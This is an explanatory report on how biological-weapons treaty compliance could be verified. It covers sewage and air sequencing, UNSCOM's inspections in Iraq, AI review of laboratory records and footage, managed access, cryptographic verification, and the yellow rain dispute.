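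Researchers now sequence on a much larger scale than they did for those collections. CASPER, an American network of laboratories, monitors sewage from 27 sites serving 13 million people. It reads about a billion pairs of fragments per sample, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026). With one such sample a week, and under the most favourable conditions in the earlier calculation, a site would reach 100 reads after roughly 0.4 per cent of its population had caught the virus, or about 4,000 people in a city of a million.

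Analysts can sometimes find a known virus much sooner. In March 2026, SecureBio (2026), an American non-profit that works with CASPER, reported that the network had detected a single measles case in an area with more than a million people. The network had found measles 21 times, but the number of cases it missed is unknown. Its fastest result took seven days from collecting the sample to notifying health officials.

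The larger volume of data also produces more flags. SecureBio's detection team, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, had built software that looks for joins between viral DNA or RNA and other material. *Testing genetic engineering detection with spike-ins* reports that scientists added three types of engineered viral particle to real sewage and the software found all three. This is encouraging, but three successes out of three show with 95 per cent confidence only that the software would detect more than about 37 per cent of such types. The result also depends on how much material the scientists add.

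By July 2025 the software had processed 892 billion read pairs and flagged 413 groups of reads, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025). It was right to flag only 43 of these groups, about 10 per cent. None of the 43 was dangerous, and most were contamination from other work in a partner's laboratory. At the same rate, CASPER's 27 sites would produce about 12 flags a week if each sent one sample of a billion read pairs a week.

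Language models have since taken over much of the checking. SecureBio gives them the flagged reads, access to a sequence database and written criteria, and lets them decide the clear cases. This has reduced the work for human reviewers by about 80 per cent, which would leave people two or three of the 12 weekly flags to examine. Checking flags is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to a larger system. A more serious worry is that a model might dismiss an important flag. The organisers could test for this by adding more engineered particles without telling the reviewers.

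### From a sample to a violation

Researchers can apply the same sequencing methods to material filtered from the air. The Belfer Center recommends that the United States expand both air and sewage monitoring to detect outbreaks earlier. Both are less useful for verification, because a laboratory that contains its microbes properly releases little to detect.

Sewage monitoring has picked up traces of development work at least once. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* reports that monitoring software correctly flagged an engineered version of cytomegalovirus, a common human virus. It came from vaccine development at one of the monitored sites. The work was harmless, but an observer with only the sequence would have known that somebody had engineered a human virus and would have needed to ask the scientists why.

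Detailed sequences can sometimes point to an innocent explanation for the presence of a pathogen. CASPER once found mumps in sewage downstream from an international airport. The virus did not match the strains circulating in the United States or the vaccine used there, but it exactly matched a vaccine used in other countries. SecureBio concluded that the source was probably a traveller who had recently received that vaccine.

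Sampling sewers near a suspect laboratory would require permission from the state under suspicion. Testing wastewater from arriving flights would partly avoid this problem, because a country could do it without sending anyone abroad. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, explains that this wastewater comes from long-distance travellers, who can spread a new pathogen quickly. In early comparisons, human viruses made up a larger share of the sequencing reads from aircraft than from city sewage. But a positive result would come only after passengers had caught the virus, and they might have caught it somewhere other than where they boarded.

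Once people are ill, samples from patients are more useful than sewage, because investigators know where to look and a sample may contain far more of the organism. Investigators can compare its genome with related strains, look for signs of engineering and work out how it probably spread. If the cause is anthrax, as at Sverdlovsk, people will probably fall ill before anyone detects the release in sewage. Identifying the organism would still not show whether it had escaped from a weapons plant, a vaccine laboratory or neither.

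### When each method could detect a programme

| Stage | Method | What it could show about a state | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Synthesis screening and records of synthesizer sales | An institute sought a particular sequence or machine | Its purpose, and anything the state made for itself |
| Development | Tests for engineering and attribution, if someone has a sample | Somebody altered an organism, possibly in a known laboratory | The sample, in most cases, and the purpose of the work |
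| Accident | Sequencing of sewage, air and patient samples | An unusual organism has reached people or the environment | Where it came from and why anyone had it |
| Use | Sequencing of victims' samples, followed by attribution | Which organism harmed people, and possibly who designed it | Who released it and on whose orders |

Screening DNA orders gives the earliest warning, before anyone has made the organism, but it is also the easiest method for a state to avoid. Sequencing samples after an accident or attack is harder to avoid because the government does not control every hospital and sewer where evidence may appear, especially outside its borders. By then, the programme may have been running for years. Iraq's programme caused no outbreak that led inspectors to it, so monitoring the country's sewage would probably not have exposed it.

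Purchase records exposed Iraq's programme, which is a counterexample to Zakaria and Naik's argument that only an investigation of an outbreak can demonstrate non-compliance. Their argument is more persuasive for genetic evidence gathered outside a laboratory, since a well-run covert laboratory may release nothing until an accident or an attack. Inspectors would usually have to take a sample inside the laboratory to get genetic evidence while a weapon is still being developed.

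## What could AI add inside laboratories and during inspections?

Publications, customs records and satellite images can suggest that a site deserves a closer look, but seldom show what the site is for. An analyst may notice in a satellite image that a building has heavy ventilation, but an inspector inside can see which rooms the ducts serve, ask a technician what happens there and check the answer against the maintenance records.

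At Al Hakam, UNSCOM's inspectors could ask why an animal-feed plant needed costly air filters. Iraq said the filters in the animal house were meant to stop diseases from spreading, but a United Nations report from April 1995 pointed out that housing for animals in feeding trials would not need them.

The inspectors could also compare what officials told them at different times. When UNSCOM produced evidence, Iraq admitted buying four filling machines in 1989 for another site, Salman Pak, and said that bombing had destroyed them in the Gulf War. But it had no scrap metal to prove this, and it had earlier said that it moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the bombing and lost none. According to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, interviews with more than 50 Iraqis helped UNSCOM conclude, by February 1995, that Iraq was hiding a weapons programme.

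### UNSCOM's monitoring system in Iraq

The Trench describes UNSCOM's work in Iraq from 1995 to 1998 as the only case of international monitoring in the biological field. UNSCOM aimed to check that Iraq did not use civilian laboratories and factories for weapons work.

UNSCOM first needed to find out what Iraq had, which took much longer than planned. Inspectors began surveying sites in the summer of 1994. Tim Trevan, a former UNSCOM official quoted in CBW Events, wrote that these surveys "became a complete muddle", partly because the Iraqi scientist responsible kept leaving out sites and equipment. That December UNSCOM sent a team to live in Baghdad and audited the ten priority sites where Iraq's information differed most from the inspectors' own. Full monitoring began in April 1995.

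The United Nations (1995) reported that the system covered 79 sites by October. Only five were vaccine or drug plants, and another five had played a significant part in the old weapons programme. The rest included 35 universities and research institutes, eight diagnostic laboratories, and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, which also use fermenters. According to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), the list had grown to more than 250 sites, 91 of which had to send in a declaration every six months.

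Some key sites also reported every month on things like staff changes, deliveries, laboratory animals, products, and water and electricity use. Inspectors could then ask about a jump in electricity use without a matching rise in output. Inspectors also put tamper-evident, bar-coded tags on important equipment, and Iraq had to notify them before moving it. The number of tagged items rose from 893 in 1997 to more than 1,300 in 1998, which suggests the inventory was still far from complete three years after monitoring began.

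Eight to ten experts in Baghdad did the daily work, usually on three-month loans from their governments, and six people in New York analysed the results. In the first six months the Baghdad team made more than 150 inspections, mostly without warning. Over 20 were at Al Hakam, so the other sites averaged fewer than two visits each. Even that rate was far higher than the failed protocol's random visits would have provided.

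UNSCOM's costs are available only for its work on all types of weapon combined. It expected to spend $25 million in 1995, not counting the people and aircraft that governments lent, and had about 80 staff at its Baghdad centre. In 1999 it estimated that modernising its cameras and sensors would cost $4 million to $5 million, and that running them would cost about $900,000 a year. Even before adjusting for inflation, its 1995 budget was about 12 times what the BWC's support unit and meetings cost in 2023.

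### What the monitors noticed and missed

The monitoring team found the 22 tonnes of unused growth medium that became part of the case against Iraq. It also repeatedly found that reports from Iraq's monitoring agency did not match the originals at the sites. Years into the work, inspectors were still discovering equipment and whole sites that Iraq should have declared.

Cameras helped much less. In April 1995, 16 of the 24 cameras at biological sites were at Al Hakam. They could only record what the plant was doing then, but Iraq had made its biological agents there years earlier. UNSCOM called cameras "only a secondary tool" in biology because footage alone could not show whether an activity was forbidden.

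Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who ran the biological monitoring in Iraq, believes that it deterred the country from restarting its biological weapons work. She considers unannounced visits by knowledgeable inspectors the most powerful tool, especially because some inspectors lived in the country. No evidence has emerged of forbidden biological work in Iraq during those years. This is consistent with her explanation, but also with Iraq having no plans to restart while it was trying to get sanctions lifted.

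### Checking a laboratory's own records

Laboratories now produce many more records than Iraq's did. Smith and colleagues explain that many use a laboratory information management system, software that keeps timestamped records of biological stocks, chemical use, equipment runs and who entered which room. Inspectors and regulators still compare much of this by hand, often across several systems and formats. A machine-learning model could learn a laboratory's normal pattern and flag departures from it, such as unusually frequent sample withdrawals or chemical use that does not fit the approved work.

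A vaccine plant's equipment log might show 40 fermenter runs in three months while its electronic notebooks describe only 34. According to the access log, the same two employees were in the room for all of the other six runs. They may have been hiding something, or testing a repaired machine and saw no reason to write it up. An inspector at the plant could interview them separately and check for a repair invoice the same afternoon. An analyst abroad would have to persuade a government to send a question under Article V, then wait for the reply.

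False alarms are therefore much easier to resolve when inspectors are already in the country. If Iraq's 91 declaring sites had each reported ten figures a month, UNSCOM would have received 10,920 figures a year. A program that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would have produced about 109 false alarms, or roughly two a week, which a resident team of eight to ten people could have checked in person.

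Some of this technology is already in use, but not for the BWC. Smith and colleagues report that drug manufacturers use AI to detect anomalies and predict equipment failures. Suppliers of laboratory software, including Benchling, LabWare and STARLIMS, now promote AI for searching or reviewing laboratory data. There is no systematic public record of how many laboratories use these products, so Smith and colleagues treat the promotion as a sign of where the products are heading. They say such a system's usefulness depends more on consistent digital records than on a sophisticated algorithm. A laboratory that keeps half its records on paper would be harder to check, and might look suspicious just because it couldn't afford to digitize them.

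The proposal is mainly meant to help laboratories check themselves and national regulators decide where to send their own inspectors. That could make a country's laboratories safer and its declarations more accurate. But in a state with a covert programme, the regulator works for the government that is breaking the treaty. Other countries would gain assurance only if foreign inspectors could examine the original logs.

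### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

Iraq's "recreated" growth medium records are the kind of forgery that a tamper-evident shared ledger is meant to prevent. Besides CBM reports and export certificates, a ledger could cover events inside a laboratory. When staff destroyed a sample, for example, the laboratory's software would send the ledger a digital fingerprint of its record of the destruction, along with details such as the date, the quantity and the person responsible. The record could stay in the laboratory until an inspector asked to check it. In a blockchain, the best-known type of shared ledger, each new block of entries is linked to the one before, so changing an old entry would break the link to the next block.

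Smith and colleagues found more evidence that ledgers are used in supply chains than in laboratories. A US Food and Drug Administration pilot project for tracing medicines included six industry-developed platforms. An Irish company, ServBlock, markets a ledger that connects to laboratory software, but there is little public information on whether laboratories use such systems.

If a ledger had been in place since 1988, Iraq could not have invented old hospital delivery records in the 1990s without their late entry dates exposing them. It could still have entered false deliveries when they were supposed to have happened. A ledger therefore works much better against a government that has to improvise a cover story once it is suspected than against one that prepared its story from the start, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat.

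### Reviewing camera footage

Nuclear inspection is the closest working example of AI in this kind of monitoring. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025. The footage has to be reviewed for undeclared movements of nuclear material, and the IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* lists video review among the tasks where AI is already saving effort.

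The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool for the European Union's nuclear inspectors, who work under the Euratom treaty. The inspectors train it to recognise periods when something relevant may have happened. In one example, it cut the number of events they had to review by hand over six months from 700 to 11. The centre, the EU's own research service, says the tool still finds everything that matters, but gives no error rate. Its scientists first train each model on limited data and then test it at length with the inspectors. Euratom is now introducing the tool in installations across the EU.

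This would be harder to copy in biology. A container of spent nuclear fuel is large and distinctive, and moving it without a declaration is a problem whatever the reason. A fermenter looks the same on camera whether its use is lawful or forbidden. AI could still count how often staff used it, flag work at odd hours and detect that someone had covered the lens. UNSCOM planned similar monitoring in the 1990s, using temperature, movement and light sensors to record how long each production run lasted. Inspectors could then compare the runs with the quantities the plant declared.

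### Documents and samples during a visit

Inspectors often have little time with documents, as the British and American visitors to Soviet institutes found in 1991. In July 1998 an UNSCOM team found a paper showing that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the paper from the chief inspector and kept it even after the Security Council demanded its return.

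An inspector with a tablet that could photograph, translate and search documents could raise a discrepancy before leaving the room. Most of the necessary technology exists. *Safeguards applications* (Evans, 2024) describes INSPECTA, a prototype assistant for nuclear inspectors that recognises text and speech and retrieves information. Its developers have demonstrated it on tasks such as checking seals. The machine learning runs on the device, so a host's documents would not have to leave the building for analysis. No equivalent has been tested publicly in a biological inspection, and hosts would have to allow inspectors to photograph their documents.

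A searchable archive of past visits might help even more. UNSCOM complained that three-month postings disrupted its work and made it hard to train people. With such an archive, an inspector who had arrived a week earlier could have looked up the filling machines at Salman Pak and found both of Iraq's accounts of them, with dates. A language model might mistranslate a technical term or miss a passage, so the inspector would also need to see the original text.

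Inspectors could also get results from samples faster. UNSCOM's resident team could take biological samples but did not do so routinely. Visiting specialists took most of the samples, and laboratories in other countries analyzed them. Handheld DNA sequencers have since become available, and scientists used them in Guinea in 2015 to track the Ebola virus, often getting results within a day. An inspector with a handheld sequencer could identify the organisms in a sample during the visit, ask about anything unexpected and take a second sample from the same place.

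A sample is most revealing when it contradicts what a site's operators say they make there. The Al Dawrah factory made vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, a viral disease of livestock, so it had no obvious need for the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin. If inspectors had found traces of that bacterium in 1991, Iraq would have had to explain them. But a government can try to remove such traces, as Iraq did before the first inspectors came. And at a plant that lawfully made anthrax vaccine, finding anthrax would prove nothing. Sequencing can also expose a company's valuable strains, so inspectors would need managed access, with software that reported only the results relevant to their question.

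### Undeclared sites and second sets of books

All these tools need a site inspectors can enter or a record they can read. UNSCOM concluded that its system could be effective "at best, at sites declared by Iraq", even though its inspectors had the right to go anywhere. Biological work can also be small. One of Iraq's first production sites had eight workers, and a site that size could fit inside a building that isn't on any list.

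A declared site can mislead inspectors too if its managers keep a second set of records. UNSCOM caught false reports by comparing them with the originals and finding differences. But if a laboratory left its secret work out of every log, AI would find the logs consistent and might make inspectors overconfident.

Hidden work may draw people, equipment and supplies away from declared sites. UNSCOM therefore tried to track national totals as well as individual sites. Tucker (1996) writes that the UN agencies also studied what Iraq could make for itself, including fermenters, to find the chokepoints where monitoring would be most useful. Software could quickly flag a missing tagged fermenter, or a specialist whose pass records show that she now comes in only two days a week. The method would work less well in a country that makes its own equipment and has thousands of biologists who change jobs.

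Iraq accepted resident inspectors because the Security Council forced it to. Revill and colleagues quote Nikita Smidovich, who worked for UNSCOM, as saying that industry "has never accepted proposals for intrusive inspections", especially routine monitoring. Unless companies and governments accept such inspections, AI systems will have only the laboratory records that their owners choose to hand over.

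## How much would companies, scientists and defence laboratories have to reveal?

Companies resist inspections largely because much of what they own is information, which a visitor can take without removing any physical object. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker 1998) cites an estimate that the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that produces human insulin are worth more than $1 billion. A rival that obtained the strain, or only its sequence, could skip years of work. Drug companies also have more to lose than most firms because they spend so much on research. *Protection Pending* (Enemark 2000) reports that American drug companies spent 19.4 per cent of their sales on research, compared with an average of 3.8 per cent across all industries.

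An AI system would need batch records, staff lists, and data on deliveries and electricity use, but rarely the strain itself. These records seem less sensitive than the strain, but they can reveal a process or a product that the company has not announced. Companies also worry about their reputations. Mahley argued in 2001 that a firm could refute a malicious accusation only at some economic cost, and that the commercial damage would probably come before the refutation. Enemark thinks the same worry gives companies a reason to let inspectors in, since a firm under suspicion wants to clear its name quickly.

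A defence laboratory's secrets are often about failures, such as vaccines that do not protect people and organisms that a detector misses, which an attacker would like to know about. Mahley added that the United States shares its results with other countries, so a leak could expose those countries' weaknesses too. But Enemark cites Falk and Wright, who wanted the United States to end its medical biodefence programme because the secrecy around such work undermines the BWC. Ending it would leave soldiers and civilians less protected, which is a serious sacrifice to make to reassure other governments.

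A laboratory could declare that it tests vaccines against a disease without giving the results, but even naming the disease may show what a government is worried about. Details of a laboratory's surroundings can also be sensitive. In January 1998 Britain proposed that declarations should describe other buildings at a declared site, such as waste treatment plants. The United States objected because its defence laboratories share their sites with secret work that has nothing to do with biology.

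For individual scientists, the most intrusive kind of monitoring would cover what they search for, what they order and what they write to colleagues. Large AI developers already scan conversations with their chatbots for signs of biological misuse. A system that covered a million life scientists and wrongly flagged one in a thousand each year would flag 1,000 innocent people a year. Over a 30-year career, a scientist would have about a 3 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged. The risk would be much higher for people who study dangerous microbes, because their searches, orders and messages routinely involve those microbes. A flag might lead to a delayed order, a refused visa or a police interview.

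David Huxsoll, a former head of the US Army's biodefence laboratory, feared that inspections would drive researchers out of biotechnology. Enemark dismisses this because health and safety inspectors already visit such facilities regularly. That is a good answer for visits to buildings, but it does not cover monitoring of scientists' messages, which health inspectors do not read.

### How harmless records give away secrets

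Suppose a monitoring body collects a drug company's monthly electricity use and its suppliers' sales of growth medium. A public tender shows that the company is building a cold store, and a register of clinical trials lists a vaccine study that ends in the spring. Each fact is of little value alone, but a rival who combined them could infer what the company is about to launch, roughly when, and how much the plant can make. Similarly, a defence laboratory's orders, its new recruits and a sudden gap in its publications could point to a threat that the country has just found it cannot stop.

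Removing names gives less protection than people expect. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, date of birth and sex could single out 87 per cent of Americans. Philippe Golle put the figure at 63 per cent in 2006, using newer census data. Someone with a staff list and a conference programme would soon be able to identify people in a laboratory's access log, even with the names removed.

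Software that links scattered records for verification would work just as well for a spy or a competitor, and storing all the records in one place would create an obvious target. Smith and colleagues warn that even metadata, such as who made an entry and when, can be sensitive, and that hackers, insiders or a misconfigured system could expose it.

Governments also have reason to worry about people with authorised access. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence services had used UNSCOM's arms control work in Iraq as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge. A state that refuses to share data because it fears espionage may be hiding a weapons programme, but the fear is reasonable even for a state that has no such programme.

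### The drug industry's position and the trial visits

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main American drug industry association, supported the aims of the BWC in a May 1996 statement but set strict conditions for inspections. It opposed routine visits and would accept inspections only in response to an alleged violation. Three-quarters of the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection, based on probable cause, and the inspected company would have the final say on what was confidential. These terms would have placed very little burden on PhRMA's members because, as Tucker notes, the industry assumed that nobody would ever show probable cause against a legitimate plant.

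Some of the hostility came from how the US government had treated the drug industry. American negotiators brought the chemical manufacturers' association into the talks on the chemical weapons treaty in 1978, and its members helped write the confidentiality rules. The association later gave the treaty its "unqualified support", which helped get it through the Senate. By contrast, the White House did not consult PhRMA before announcing a new position on biological inspections in January 1998.

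Not everyone in the industry agreed with PhRMA's objections. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, later brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers, who drew up detailed plans for trial inspections of commercial sites.

Several other governments had already held trials, including Britain, which ran practice inspections in early 1994. According to Enemark, the organisers concluded that inspectors needed evidence from every part of a facility to reach an informed judgement, and that preparation and limits on access reduced the risk to commercial secrets. They also thought portable identification kits would help both sides, since the host would not have to let samples leave the site.

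Pearson (1997), in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*, describes three more trials, which governments reported to the protocol negotiators in July 1996:

- Canada practised on one of its own defence research establishments. The team found that comparing different records was the best way to clear up apparent discrepancies.
- Britain and Brazil visited the Instituto Butantan in São Paulo. In a short time the team came to understand the site much better than the declaration alone allowed, without harming any commercial interest.
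- Australia inspected a biotechnology company and concluded that routine inspections need not disrupt production or endanger confidential information.

These results are evidence against the claim that any visit would give away secrets, but the conditions were favourable because the hosts had agreed to take part and the visitors wanted the idea to work. A harder test would have been to give the team's notes to a rival company's engineers and ask what they could infer. Today a tester could give the notes to an AI model, along with the host's patents and job advertisements. The trials were also weak evidence about detection, because none of the hosts was known to be hiding a weapons programme. The European Union, which favoured such visits, admitted in 1996 that a visit was unlikely to uncover concrete evidence, though it might uncover inconsistencies that inspectors could pursue.

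Even if visits are tolerable, governments have to agree on which facilities will receive them. *Visits* (Pearson, 1999) examines a proposal from the Non-Aligned Movement and other states that left open whether random visits should go to every declared facility or only to biodefence and highest-containment laboratories. The narrower option would have spared nearly all companies and put the burden on defence laboratories, most of them in richer countries. Pearson objected that any group of facilities exempt from visits would gradually become careless about its declarations. In 2001, one delegation wanted the protocol to stop mentioning commercial secrets. Mahley quoted it as saying that they were a concern of "only a few advanced countries".

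### How managed access works

Managed access is the compromise that negotiators devised for the chemical treaty, with help from the American chemical industry. Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, a paper that first appeared in August 2000, explain that the draft protocol contained almost identical rules. A visit would go roughly as follows:

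1. The inspectors and the host negotiate what the team will do and which places it will see.
2. The host protects what it considers confidential. Managers may switch off computers, lock up documents, cover equipment with cloth and decide where the team may take samples.
3. The inspectors ask for what they need to answer their question. If the host refuses something on grounds of confidentiality, they have to respect that.
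4. The host must then make every reasonable effort to answer the question in another way.

Suppose inspectors want to know whether a covered fermenter is larger than the plant declared. The manager does not want them to see its fittings, so she lets them measure the outside of the cover and shows them the delivery note with the price blacked out. To check production, they might pick batches at random and see only the dates and volumes. The Australian team did something similar, choosing production records at random so that the company did not have to open all of them.

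Under the chemical treaty, inspectors' access depends on the risk. They have automatic access to the declared facilities that handle the most dangerous chemicals. At ordinary chemical plants, they have automatic access only to the site as a whole, and the host manages access to the buildings. A biological version would be harder to write because the BWC bans purposes rather than particular organisms.

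Klotz and colleagues included PhRMA representatives and members of the Federation of American Scientists, who disagreed about routine visits but agreed on managed access. They wanted American law to let the site manager, rather than the government, decide what inspectors could see at private facilities. They also wanted companies to help review declarations and comment on proposed inspectors, and everyone on a visit to sign a confidentiality agreement. Sullivan and Gorka (2000), in *The bioweapons convention's impact on bioindustry*, also favoured managed access.

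At an honest company, the site manager is the right person to decide what to withhold, because she knows which details are valuable. At Al Hakam, however, the manager was part of the weapons programme. Treaty rules apply to everyone, so a right that protects an American vaccine maker would also protect a plant like Al Hakam. Enemark reports that Tucker acknowledges the objection that managed access assumes a lot of good faith. A site that withholds something must offer inspectors another way to answer their question, which keeps managed access from becoming a right to refuse. Pakistan wanted to weaken this duty by creating zones that inspectors could not enter at all, and China and Russia also called for tighter limits on access.

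### What can cryptography protect?

Managed access protects secrets during an inspection by letting the site cover sensitive items. Several newer techniques aim to protect data in a similar way, by letting an outsider learn the answer to a question without seeing the underlying records. Smith and colleagues note that other sectors already use such methods to compare encrypted data, but that the biological weapons regime has no agreed norms for balancing openness and confidentiality.

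**Computation on encrypted data.** Some forms of encryption let a computer add or compare figures it cannot read. A related method, secret sharing, is easier to follow. Suppose three suppliers have sold 12, 5 and 22 tonnes of growth medium to the same country, and none wants to reveal its sales. Each splits its figure into three random parts and sends one part to each of three computers run by different organisations.

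| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 50 | −45 | 7 | 12 |
| Supplier B | −20 | 31 | −6 | 5 |
| Supplier C | 8 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Sum | 38 | −11 | 12 | 39 |

The computers publish only their sums, which add up to 39 tonnes, about what Iraq bought in 1988. In a real system, the random parts would come from such a large range that a single one would reveal nothing. Each supplier's figure stays secret unless the computers' operators collude, but the total is public, so if there were only two suppliers, each could subtract its own sales to find the other's. If a supplier left out a shipment, the total would be wrong and the calculation would not detect it.

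With a zero-knowledge proof, a laboratory can convince others that its records satisfy a rule without revealing the records. It might first publish a digital fingerprint of its stock log, so that any later change to the log could be detected. It could then prove that the growth medium it bought, minus what it used, matches what remains in store to within 2 per cent. Outsiders would learn that the figures balance, but not how much the laboratory makes. However, the proof covers only what is in the log. If staff recorded a secret production run as a legitimate one, or used medium from a purchase they never logged, the proof would still be valid.

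SecureDNA, a free service for DNA manufacturers, screens orders without being able to read them. The manufacturer's computer cuts the sequence into short overlapping pieces and disguises each with a random number. Several servers, each holding part of a secret key, then transform the disguised pieces. The manufacturer's computer removes the random number, leaving a coded version of each piece. A database compares these codes with those of dangerous sequences, and a match means that the order contains a piece of one of them.

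SecureDNA's screening method hides a company's unpublished designs from the screener. It also keeps customers from seeing the list of dangerous sequences, because the list would be useful to an attacker. The manufacturer still sees the order, since it has to make the DNA. Like other screening, SecureDNA cannot check DNA that a state makes for itself.

**Analysis on the host's premises.** Inspectors could also run their software on a computer inside the plant, where it would search the plant's records, and only its answer would leave the building. Both sides would have to trust the machine. The host would fear a hidden channel that leaked its data, and the inspectors would fear that the host had altered the program to report compliance. Specialists in nuclear arms control have faced the same problem with devices for checking warheads. It helps if the two sides inspect the code together and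 choose at random between identical computers, but neither step shows that the host has connected all its records.

The answers can leak information too. An inspector who asks how much the plant made in March, and then how much it made in March without line 4, can subtract to find the output of line 4. The host can limit the number of questions or add small random errors to the answers. These errors protect individual details well, but they can also hide a small discrepancy that may be the only sign of a covert programme.

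These techniques can keep data secret, and some can prove that a calculation was correct, but none can show that the input is complete. A calculation on a false or partial record gives a false or partial answer. The techniques might still improve completeness indirectly, because a supplier that refuses to hand its sales ledger to a foreign government might agree to an encrypted comparison with the buyer's records.

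### Where more intrusion stops helping

Inspectors learn less from each extra record they open. Suppose a vaccine plant has records of 200 batches, of which 10 are false, and that an inspector who opens a false record always recognises it. If the team picks n records at random, the chance that it misses all ten is:

(200 − n)/200 × (199 − n)/199 × … × (191 − n)/191

The last column of the table also assumes that half of all cheating plants do not record their secret batches at all.

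| Records opened | Chance of detection if the false records are in the books | Average chance if half of cheating plants keep secret batches off the books |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 20% |
| 20 | 66% | 33% |
| 40 | 90% | 45% |
| 80 | 99% | 50% |
| 200 | 100% | 50% |

The first 40 records bring the team to 90 per cent. Opening the other 160 would add only 10 points but would expose everything the company has recorded about its production. An honest company therefore has good reason to accept a random sample and to resist a demand for all 200.

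In the last column, detection stops rising at 50 per cent however many records the inspectors read. Only other evidence, such as suppliers' sales or a witness, would raise it further. The figures are illustrative, but UNSCOM met a similar limit in Iraq, where it kept finding undeclared sites despite its right to enter any building.

American officials rejected the protocol in 2001 partly because even very intrusive inspections would miss some violations. That is also an argument for modest inspections, because the early gains require the least disclosure. Sweden and the Netherlands argued in 1996 that a fairly small number of visits could deter governments from misusing declared sites. That depends on how a government weighs a small risk of exposure, which the trial visits could not measure.

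### Watching everyone

One way past the limit would be to watch people everywhere, so that nobody could work in secret. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, which represents a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One of his examples is a world in which almost anyone could make a weapon of mass destruction from simple materials. If even a few people were willing to use it, catching most offenders afterwards would not prevent the destruction.

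Bostrom therefore imagines a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can intervene at once. He argues that if such a dangerous technology appeared, protecting the world from it would require far more preventive policing and global governance than exists today, and that this need might justify drawbacks that would otherwise be unacceptable. He does not recommend building the panopticon now.

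The first objection is that the system would restrict liberty even if nobody misused it. People who know that software is listening to every conversation will avoid saying lawful things that might look bad. The system would also make many errors. If it wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, that would be about 8,000 people a day worldwide.

Abuse of power is a greater danger. A system that can find a secret laboratory could also be used to find a journalist's source or an opposition meeting, and a government that controlled it would be very hard to remove. Bostrom acknowledges these risks, including that surveillance could entrench a despotic regime. The disagreement is about whether a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, is likely enough, and milder safeguards weak enough, to justify them. For biological weapons, the case for such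 surveillance is stronger against individuals or small groups than against states, because a state programme usually involves many people, buildings and purchases, which give outsiders more chances to notice it without watching everyone.

If each government ran its own panopticon, a state that broke the treaty would control the recordings of its own scientists. The Soviet Union already watched its citizens closely, and the KGB used its powers to confiscate the hospital records from Sverdlovsk. An international panopticon would avoid this problem only if governments let foreigners watch their generals and weapons designers, which is far more than any government has accepted. Total surveillance could also prevent defections, which have been the best source of evidence for outsiders. Pasechnik exposed Biopreparat after defecting, which would have been much harder if he had been made to wear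 a microphone.

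## Who would run the system, and could an accused state contest its findings?

If a monitoring system correctly flagged a secret weapons laboratory, the accused government would deny the charge, its allies would call the system biased, and everyone else would have to decide whom to believe. Three earlier accusations, made without AI, ended without a finding that both sides accepted.

### Yellow rain

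On 13 September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins to its Vietnamese and Laotian allies for use against resistance forces in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees from the Hmong, a highland people who had fought for the CIA in Laos, described a sticky yellow liquid that fell like rain and made people vomit blood. They handed in leaves with yellow spots, and a laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported finding trichothecenes, a group of fungal toxins, in some samples. American officials also said they had compelling secret intelligence but refused to release it (Tucker 2001, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*).

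The UN sent a group of experts, but Laos and Vietnam refused to let them visit the alleged attack sites. The experts had only refugee interviews to rely on, and they reported in December 1982 that they could not call the allegations proven but could not disregard the circumstantial evidence either.

The samples were more conclusive because several governments could test them. In January 1982 a British scientist found under a microscope that one was mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the attackers had added pollen to help keep the toxin in victims' lungs. But the grains were hollow, as they are after bees have digested them, and no two spots contained the same mixture. In March 1984 three researchers in Thailand watched wild honeybees, flying too high to be easily seen, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots on about an acre of ground. One of the three was Matthew Meselson,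 who later led the study of the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that a US Army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes. British, French and Swedish government laboratories found none either. Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down, and a US Navy researcher found that they could disappear from the surface of a leaf within a week. But the Minnesota laboratory had reported its highest level in a sample that was seven months old, so rapid decay would cast doubt on that result too.

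Starting in 1983, a joint team from the State and Defense departments interviewed refugees again and found that some had repeated hearsay. The US government neither published the team's conclusions nor withdrew the charge. Tucker still considered the matter unresolved in 2001. Meselson and Robinson, drawing on declassified files, conclude that the evidence can be explained without any chemical or biological weapons other than riot-control agents. Meselson was the leading critic of the charge and therefore not a neutral judge, but the four governments' test results do not depend on him.

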